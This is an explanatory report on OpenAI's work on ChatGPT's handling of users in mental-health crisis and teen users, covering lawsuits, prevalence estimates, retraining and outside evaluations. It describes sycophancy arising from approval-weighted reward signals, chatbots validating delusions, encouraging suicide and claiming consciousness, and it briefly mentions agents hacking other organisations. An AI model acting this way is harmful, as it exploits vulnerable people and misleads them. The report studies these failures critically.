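# OpenAI's safety work on sensitive conversations, mental health and teenage users

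## The cases that led OpenAI to act, and what it promised

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By October 2025 more than 800 million people were using it every week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. A small share of them talk to it during a mental health crisis or come to depend on it. Sensitive conversations are chats that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking or self-harm, or emotional reliance. Emotional reliance is OpenAI's term for attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In 2025 families began to sue OpenAI over the deaths of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT. The company then set out to change how the chatbot answers people in distress and how it treats users under 18.

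### How a chat model learns to please

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a passage, but it does not behave like an assistant until it has gone through post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. Engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, and this weighting shapes the finished model.

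Giving too much weight to human approval leads to sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of that approval, through flattery and agreement instead of a better answer. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.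 It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update did well on the standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their reactions and usage. Some in-house testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. Managers relied on the test results and launched the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

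The New York Times investigated the same episode and gave a harsher account. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a candidate that staff labelled "HH" won A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI wrote in its post that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because several of the later lawsuits rest on the claim that OpenAI ignored internal warnings. Withdrawing the update did not remove the problem, since the March version that replaced it also had sycophancy issues.

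### What OpenAI knew about its heaviest users

OpenAI had evidence about emotional use before the April update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that in 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how ChatGPT affected people's wellbeing. A new voice mode prompted the study because it sounded so human that outside testers told it they would miss it. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people they had recruited to use ChatGPT daily.

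Voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. This is a correlation, and comparing heavy and light users cannot show whether heavy use led to the worse outcomes or whether lonely or unwell people used the chatbot more.

Based on the result, the safety researchers proposed reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. That criticism of the study is fair, but it is a weak reason to withhold a reminder that would do little harm if the finding were wrong. OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, until reports arrived of how badly some users had fared.

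In March 2025, the month the study came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The Times eventually identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder. Journalists found these cases one by one, so the count is weak evidence of how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

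### The Raine case

One of the three was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. According to *'Suicide coach'* (Courthouse News, 2025), they allege that ChatGPT began as their son's homework assistant and over several months came to affirm his feeling that life is meaningless and encourage him to end his life. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The withdrawn GPT-4o update played no part in this, because OpenAI released it almost two weeks after Adam died.

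The parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took care. They argue that OpenAI had the means to recognise dangerous conversations, stop them or pass them to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. This part of the case looks easier to resolve than what caused a death, because OpenAI's internal records should show what its systems detected and what the company did about it.

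In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and loosened its self-harm safeguards to increase engagement, and had instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user brought up self-harm, Platformer reported. If true, the allegations would make the case less about carelessness and more about a deliberate choice. But the instruction may have been meant to protect users, since abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person could also do harm. Evidence of why OpenAI wrote it would have to come from the company's documents and witnesses.

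In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm to misuse of the product, pointing to terms of use that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That figure, if correct, is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't refute the parents' claim, because the chatbot could still have given dangerous answers in between. The company's conduct of the case also drew criticism. Its lawyers had asked the family for a full list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies, and the Raines' lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

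### The 120-day plan and what came after it

On 2 September 2025, one week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a plan for the remaining 120 days of the year. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) repeated four aims from the week before: intervening with more people in crisis, making it easier to reach emergency services and expert help, letting users connect with trusted contacts, and strengthening protections for teenagers.

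OpenAI's most concrete technical promise was that it would soon route some conversations in which its system detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through the context at length before they answer. OpenAI trains them to reason about written safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment, and in its tests they followed those rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month, including notifications to a parent when the system detected a teenager in acute distress. It listed break reminders, which the safety researchers had once struggled to promote, among the features already in place.

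OpenAI also said that an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI would advise it on youth development, mental health and the way people interact with computers. It already had a separate network of more than 250 physicians, and over 90 of them, from 30 countries, had contributed to research on how its models should behave in mental health contexts. The company said it remained accountable for its decisions.

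Emergency services and trusted contacts got no date of their own in the plan, only a general intention to launch as much as possible that year. Nor did OpenAI set a target, such as a rate of bad answers it meant to get below, against which an outsider could judge the result. The main measures that followed were these:

- September 2025: OpenAI launched parental controls and announced its plan for age prediction, a system for estimating whether a user is under 18.
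- October 2025: it retrained ChatGPT's default model for sensitive conversations and published estimates of how many users show signs of distress.
- January 2026: it began rolling out age prediction.
- August 2026: it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter defaults.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing during the same months. Users missed the warmth of GPT-4o, and in October 2025 OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition that month, and the company wanted five percent more daily users by the end of the year, according to The Decoder. OpenAI was therefore trying to reduce unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT while giving people more reason to return to it, though this doesn't prove that the safety work was insincere.

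### The lawsuits multiply

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California state courts on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Adams's son had killed her and then himself. According to a second Fortune report (2025), the estate claims that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother.

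The lawyers behind the November suits asked for one judge to handle their seven cases and the Raines' together, arguing that the cases allege the same defects in the same product. The alleged defects are design features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a persistent push to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability that can displace human relationships. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, opposed it.

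Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases, including four later additions. Murphy paused all of them, including the Raines' suit, which was the first filed, until a coordination judge was in place. Under this kind of coordination, each family keeps its own claim while one court manages the shared evidence and legal questions. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective.

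Two other rulings that spring also concerned procedure or immediate protection. On 13 April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI had argued that the parallel case in state court made the suit redundant, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The same month a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. His former girlfriend had sued because she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued.

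By then plaintiffs were also suing over violence against strangers. In late April 2026 families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits over a school shooting there in February. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence and failed to alert the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known looks harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI did flag the shooter's account.

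State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida filed in June, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own state's courts. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents especially, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. A consumer protection claim like this depends on what the company said and knew, so the states may have an easier task than a family that must connect a chatbot to a particular death. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common, so the suits should not count as eight independent investigations.

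Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want limits on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. That demand has little to do with teenagers in distress and stems from separate incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The reply relies on measures that OpenAI introduced after the first deaths, so it does not answer the claims about what the company did before those deaths.

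Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His case differs from those in which a user is already in crisis when they start using ChatGPT. A safeguard designed to detect expressions of suicidal intent might not detect the risk in philosophical conversations until late.

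The coordinated proceeding had grown from 12 cases to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published that day, described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

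## Counting the conversations that show distress

The lawsuits and press investigations did not show how many people use ChatGPT in a similar state in an ordinary week. For a time OpenAI did not know either. During the crises of early 2025, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI published estimates for all three kinds of sensitive conversation on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

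### How OpenAI produced the estimates

For each kind of sensitive conversation, OpenAI wrote a taxonomy, a detailed guide that lists the signs to look for and the desired and undesired answers. It looked for those signs in real ChatGPT conversations and asked outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions. For each category, it then gave the share of people active in a given week who showed those signs and the share of all messages that contained them.

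| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

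Platformer converted OpenAI's figures into numbers of people. OpenAI says some users show more than one sign, so adding the numbers together counts those users more than once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added them and got nearly three million people. If the overlap were as large as possible, the total would be 1.2 million. The true number is between these two totals, but OpenAI did not publish the size of the overlap.

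The two percentages in the suicide row use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, which can mean thinking about suicide without any plan. The estimate of 1.2 million users would probably be higher under the wider definition, which would also count people who only hint at suicide.

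The share of messages showing distress is lower than the share of users showing it because people in distress also use ChatGPT for other things. If users with signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would contain such a sign. This estimate is rough because the 0.01% figure for messages could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, a threefold range.

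The three categories do not cover all distress. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not give depression its own category, reasoning that its work on suicide and self-harm already dealt with the most acute form. The table would normally leave out a depressed person who never mentions suicide, or someone with an eating disorder.

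OpenAI left out most of what an outsider would need to check the estimates. It did not publish how many conversations it examined, the dates they covered, whether software or people judged them, how often those judgements were wrong, or the margins of error. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, contains test scores for the model but nothing on how the company estimated prevalence.

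### False alarms and missed cases

A system that searches for rare events will miss some real cases and wrongly flag some people (false positives). Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Tuning a system to catch more real cases usually produces more false positives. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

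The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 700 of one million users, or 0.07%, show signs of psychosis or mania. A system with 80% recall flags 560 of them and misses 140. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 999,300 users, or about 500 people, it flags about 1,060 users in total. That is 0.106% of all users, and only about 53% of the flags are correct. A company that published the raw share of flagged users would overstate the true rate by about half, even though its system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the users without signs.

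Small changes in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the rate in the example doubled to 0.1%, the flagged share would rise to about 0.156% even if the users stayed the same. With no false positives, the system would flag only 0.056% and understate the problem.

A company that knows its error rates can correct for them. If *p* is the true rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then the flagged share *q* is:

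*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

OpenAI did not say whether it made a correction like this before it published the 0.07% figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 560,000 is too high or too low.

Counting users instead of messages can make false alarms more common. If a system judges each message separately, a person who writes a lot has many chances to trigger one. If it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, which is higher than the whole published rate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI has not published its rule for counting a person, but it may avoid this problem by requiring several signs, and it mentions "aggregate signs" in its description of suicide detection.

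### What the percentages cannot show

OpenAI counted possible signs in text, so none of these figures is a rate of illness. To diagnose psychosis, a clinician would want to know how long the symptoms had lasted and whether drugs or another illness could explain them. A novelist drafting a paranoid character or someone pasting in a worrying message from a relative might produce similar text.

The figures also don't measure how much harm ChatGPT caused. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and OpenAI itself wrote that such distress is present in all human societies. ChatGPT may have made some of these users worse and helped others, but the figures count them all together.

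*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a later medical study, searched patient records at one US institution for "AI psychosis", an informal term for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen through conversations with a chatbot. It found such cases in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis and concluded that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures. But the study's percentage is a share of people already diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI's are shares of all users and all messages. The study also counted only cases in which somebody had recorded a link to AI, whereas OpenAI counted possible signs whatever their cause. Because of these differences, the similarity between the percentages is not evidence that either is correct.

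OpenAI's 0.15% covers one week, so it can't be compared directly with population surveys that cover a year. According to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, whose figures Platformer set beside OpenAI's, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The gap between the two figures doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually safe. Among a fixed group of users, the yearly rate would also be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if entirely different people did so each week. OpenAI has not published how many of the same people show signs from week to week, so the yearly rate could be anywhere in that range.

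Even a yearly figure from OpenAI would not be comparable to the survey's. Surveys ask people directly about suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI can count only those who bring the subject up with a chatbot. OpenAI also counts only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, which is a stricter test than serious thoughts, and it includes users of all ages around the world.

OpenAI also did not give separate rates for teenagers. Its age-prediction system was not yet in use in October 2025, so the company had no reliable way to distinguish them from adults. Applying the 0.15% figure to teenage users would be a guess that could be too high or too low.

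### Altman's claim and the demand for proof

On 14 October 2025, 13 days before the estimates came out, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the serious mental health problems with ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Dataconomy (2025) wrote that Altman presented the estimates as support for his claim about mitigation, which is doubtful because they had not yet been published.

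Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and led product safety there in 2021, answered in a New York Times essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He argued that OpenAI should prove the problems were under control before it brought back erotica, because it had originally prohibited erotica over users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots. He distrusted the company partly because of its sycophantic update of April 2025. He estimated that the missing test for sycophancy would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

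Adler called the October statistics a small step, but objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether anything had improved. He proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

The objection is valid for the number of people in distress, because OpenAI gave no earlier figure. It is less fair to the rest of the announcement, where OpenAI compared the new model's answers with those of the August version and reported 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses. That comparison used production traffic, which suggests that OpenAI had some way of finding sensitive conversations from before the October update. It could therefore probably have estimated their prevalence in August.

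Still, an August figure would not have settled whether Altman was right. Prevalence can fall because people in distress stop confiding in ChatGPT, or rise because better answers encourage more of them to confide, and it also changes as the user base grows. Altman's claim was about the harm ChatGPT does. Testing it would require following what happens to people during and after these conversations, which is much harder than counting the conversations.

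Other critics focused on scale. OpenAI had described these conversations as extremely rare, but Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies technology use among young adults, told the BBC that although 0.07% sounds small, it can still be quite a few people among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI agreed that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people and said it was taking the matter seriously, according to the BBC's report as carried by MyJoyOnline. These conversations are hard to detect accurately because they are rare, but OpenAI has so many users that they are still a serious public health matter.

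The criticism that OpenAI measured itself is harder to answer. It chose the definitions, ran the search and decided what to publish, and nobody without access to the conversations can repeat the work. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, and points out that OpenAI put its claimed improvement in the subtitle of the October post. Still, a company interested only in its image would be unlikely to volunteer that over a million people a week may be planning suicide while using its product. Robin Feldman, a law professor at the University of California who directs an institute on AI law, told the BBC that OpenAI deserved credit for sharing the statistics. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but a weaker one to withhold the sample size and error rates, which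 would not identify anyone.

OpenAI's best defence is that it presented the numbers as tentative, calling them an initial analysis and its current best estimates. It warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly, that they might change materially as its taxonomies, methods and users' behaviour changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. These caveats are honest, but a lack of comparability would make Adler's quarterly reports much less useful unless OpenAI ran the old and new methods on the same conversations whenever it switched.

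### The search for a second count

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published a second set of prevalence figures by early December 2026, although it has returned to the subject several times.

OpenAI's closest thing to a follow-up was its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published on 12 November 2025. During A/B tests of the new models, OpenAI measured how often they gave undesired responses in real sensitive conversations. It reported whether the rate seemed to have gone up or down but not the rate itself, and it did not update its estimate of the share of users in distress. It warned that the measurements had wide error bars. For example, if 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 such people, and even fewer would have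 received undesired responses.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not revise the percentages. Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, multiplied the October shares by 900 million and got 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.3 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures are extrapolations that assume the rates stayed the same while OpenAI changed both the model and the product.

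In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) called high-risk cases rare and uncommon but gave no number for how often they occur. OpenAI published its first report on teenage use on 7 October 2026, after months of estimating users' ages. Its main figures, as described in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), were that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. Time spent is a poor measure of how often conversations show distress, because a teenager can disclose a suicide plan in a few minutes.

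## Changing ChatGPT's answers and testing the change

OpenAI also used its taxonomies to decide how ChatGPT should answer people in distress. On 3 October 2025 it released an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, the chatbot's default model, that it had retrained for this purpose. It published the test results and its prevalence estimates on 27 October.

### How OpenAI retrained the model

OpenAI follows five steps. It maps the kinds of harm that could occur, then measures them with test conversations, real ChatGPT traffic and user research. Mental health and safety experts from outside the company review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrains the model and changes the product, and measures again to see whether the answers have improved.

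OpenAI can use the same taxonomy to train ChatGPT and to grade its answers, because it describes both desired and undesired answers. In one example OpenAI published, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. In the desired answer, ChatGPT thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to human company, not replace it, and asks why talking to people feels harder. In another example, a frightened user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that no aircraft can do this, offers breathing and grounding exercises, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or the US crisis line 988.

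More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, from a network that had grown to nearly 300 clinicians. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. The figure of 170 therefore counts everyone who did any of these jobs, not a panel that examined and approved the finished model.

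Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to emotional dependency and distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She founded the company's Model Policy team and spent three years there before leaving for Anthropic.

### Routing messages to another model

Retraining the default model did not help people who had chosen a different one, such as GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing the router it had promised in its 120-day plan. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley said the router covers sensitive and emotional topics in general, and may send messages about them to a version of GPT-5 designed for those topics instead of a reasoning model. The router chooses a model for each message, so the user's chosen model may answer the next one. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they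 ask.

Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users. ChatGPT could now answer them with a model they had not picked, and would tell them only if they asked. A sudden change of tone could feel like rejection to someone confiding in a chatbot. But GPT-4o was the model most closely linked to the documented delusions, so exempting its users would have left out many of the people the router was meant to protect.

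The dispute returned in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim with 14 scripted conversations, each run five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Software scored the 2,100 answers on scales from 1 to 10. Empathy was almost the same for GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on detecting crises (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70), as it was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

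These differences are small, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring software. Nobody had yet checked the software's scores against those of human experts. The study is weak evidence that users were wrong about the loss of warmth, since a program's empathy score may not measure what they valued in GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI tested the October model in three ways, and did not use the same baseline for all of them.

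| Test | Baseline | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic: fall in undesired responses | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses | GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Automated tests: share of compliant answers | GPT-5 of 15 August | from 27% to 92% | from 77% to 91% | from 50% to 97% |

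The automated scores are compliance rates, so they must be converted to reductions in failures to be comparable with the other rows. If compliance rose from 27% to 92%, failures fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction (65/73). The same calculation gives reductions of 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance.

The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did, even though their baseline was the older model, GPT-4o. If the August version of GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o, the improvement over GPT-4o should have been larger. The clinicians rated different conversations, which may explain part of the gap, but there are also reasons to think the automated tests make the new model look better than it is.

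OpenAI says in the system card addendum that it built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. If two equally good models each failed on 10% of prompts, but on unrelated ones, a test made only of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but it would still have lowered the August score. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had in August, failures fell by slightly less than half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%.

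OpenAI also grades the answers itself, using a language model to check them against company policy. The company trained the new model to follow the same rules. The addendum reports nearly identical scores for delusions and emotional reliance but describes them more narrowly, as measuring whether an answer avoided content that OpenAI prohibits, which an answer could do without being much help.

The test on production traffic doesn't rely on hand-picked cases and is the most relevant of the three, but OpenAI published only the relative change. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but they would mean very different things for users. OpenAI credits the suicide and self-harm result to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so retraining may not account for all of it.

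Clinicians themselves often disagreed about what a good answer was. They reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two clinicians each called half the answers undesired, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If each called only 20% undesired, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI did not publish the proportion of answers that clinicians called undesired, which is needed to calculate the real kappa.

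The ratings can still show which model is better on average, as long as the disagreements don't favour one of them. That assumption is safer when raters don't know which model wrote an answer, but OpenAI does not say whether its clinicians knew. The automated score of 92% also looks less impressive when experts disagree on about a quarter of answers, because it measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, and some competent clinicians would apply a different standard.

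### Outside tests of delusional conversations

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before the update. They wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar messages without them. They sent each message once to GPT-4o, to the free version and to GPT-5 Auto, which was then the paid default. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in one message a woman suspected that a clone had replaced her husband, and ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues".

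For GPT-5 Auto, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 9.08 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the others. The odds ratio was 14.15 for GPT-4o and 43.37 for the free version. These figures come from the preprint. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives matching figures of nine and 43 from the article *JAMA Psychiatry* published in March 2026. Some reports, such as Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026), use 26 for the free version, but that number comes from a separate analysis that combined all three versions.

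If 5% of the ordinary messages received a poor answer, an odds ratio of 9.08 would imply that about 32% of the psychotic ones did, which is roughly six times the rate, not nine times.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The confidence intervals are wide, at 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto and 6 to 37 for GPT-4o, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It shows that ChatGPT handled psychotic messages badly in August, but it can't show whether the October update helped.

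*New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (eWeek, December 2025) reported similar criticism from psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, who had tested the free version of ChatGPT-5.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of improvement. In September 2025 a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end the chatbot had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. The default model could therefore still build up a delusion only weeks before the update.

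On 16 December the researchers gave this transcript to five models as though each had written the chatbot's side. They then sent each model messages such as a proposal to stop taking psychiatric medication. They repeated most of these messages with only the first 50 turns of the transcript and with no history. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risk and safety.

The original May 2024 version of GPT-4o got worse as the conversation history grew. Its average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, and its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI had released that month, improved with more history, as its risk score fell from 0.33 with none to 0.04 after 50 turns and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. When Lee wanted a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused to write it and instead drafted one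 asking for their support.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as GPT-5.2, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both released in November 2025, did about as badly as GPT-4o. Newer models were not automatically safer, so it is more likely that OpenAI's safety work made a difference. But the study used one fictional user and mostly one answer per test, and it did not compare the models from immediately before and after the October update.

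*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later set of tests built from real transcripts, gave similar results. The rate of endorsing delusions was 36.7% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for GPT-5.4. Misleading claims about the chatbot's own sentience fell less, from 45.4% to 13.9%. OpenAI appears to have been more successful at stopping the model from agreeing with delusions than at stopping it from presenting itself as a conscious companion.

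Evidence from real conversations is less reassuring about the first GPT-5 models. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages in 19 users' chat logs. It reports sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats, though these made up only 11.8% of the total, too few to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

### Early signs are harder to catch

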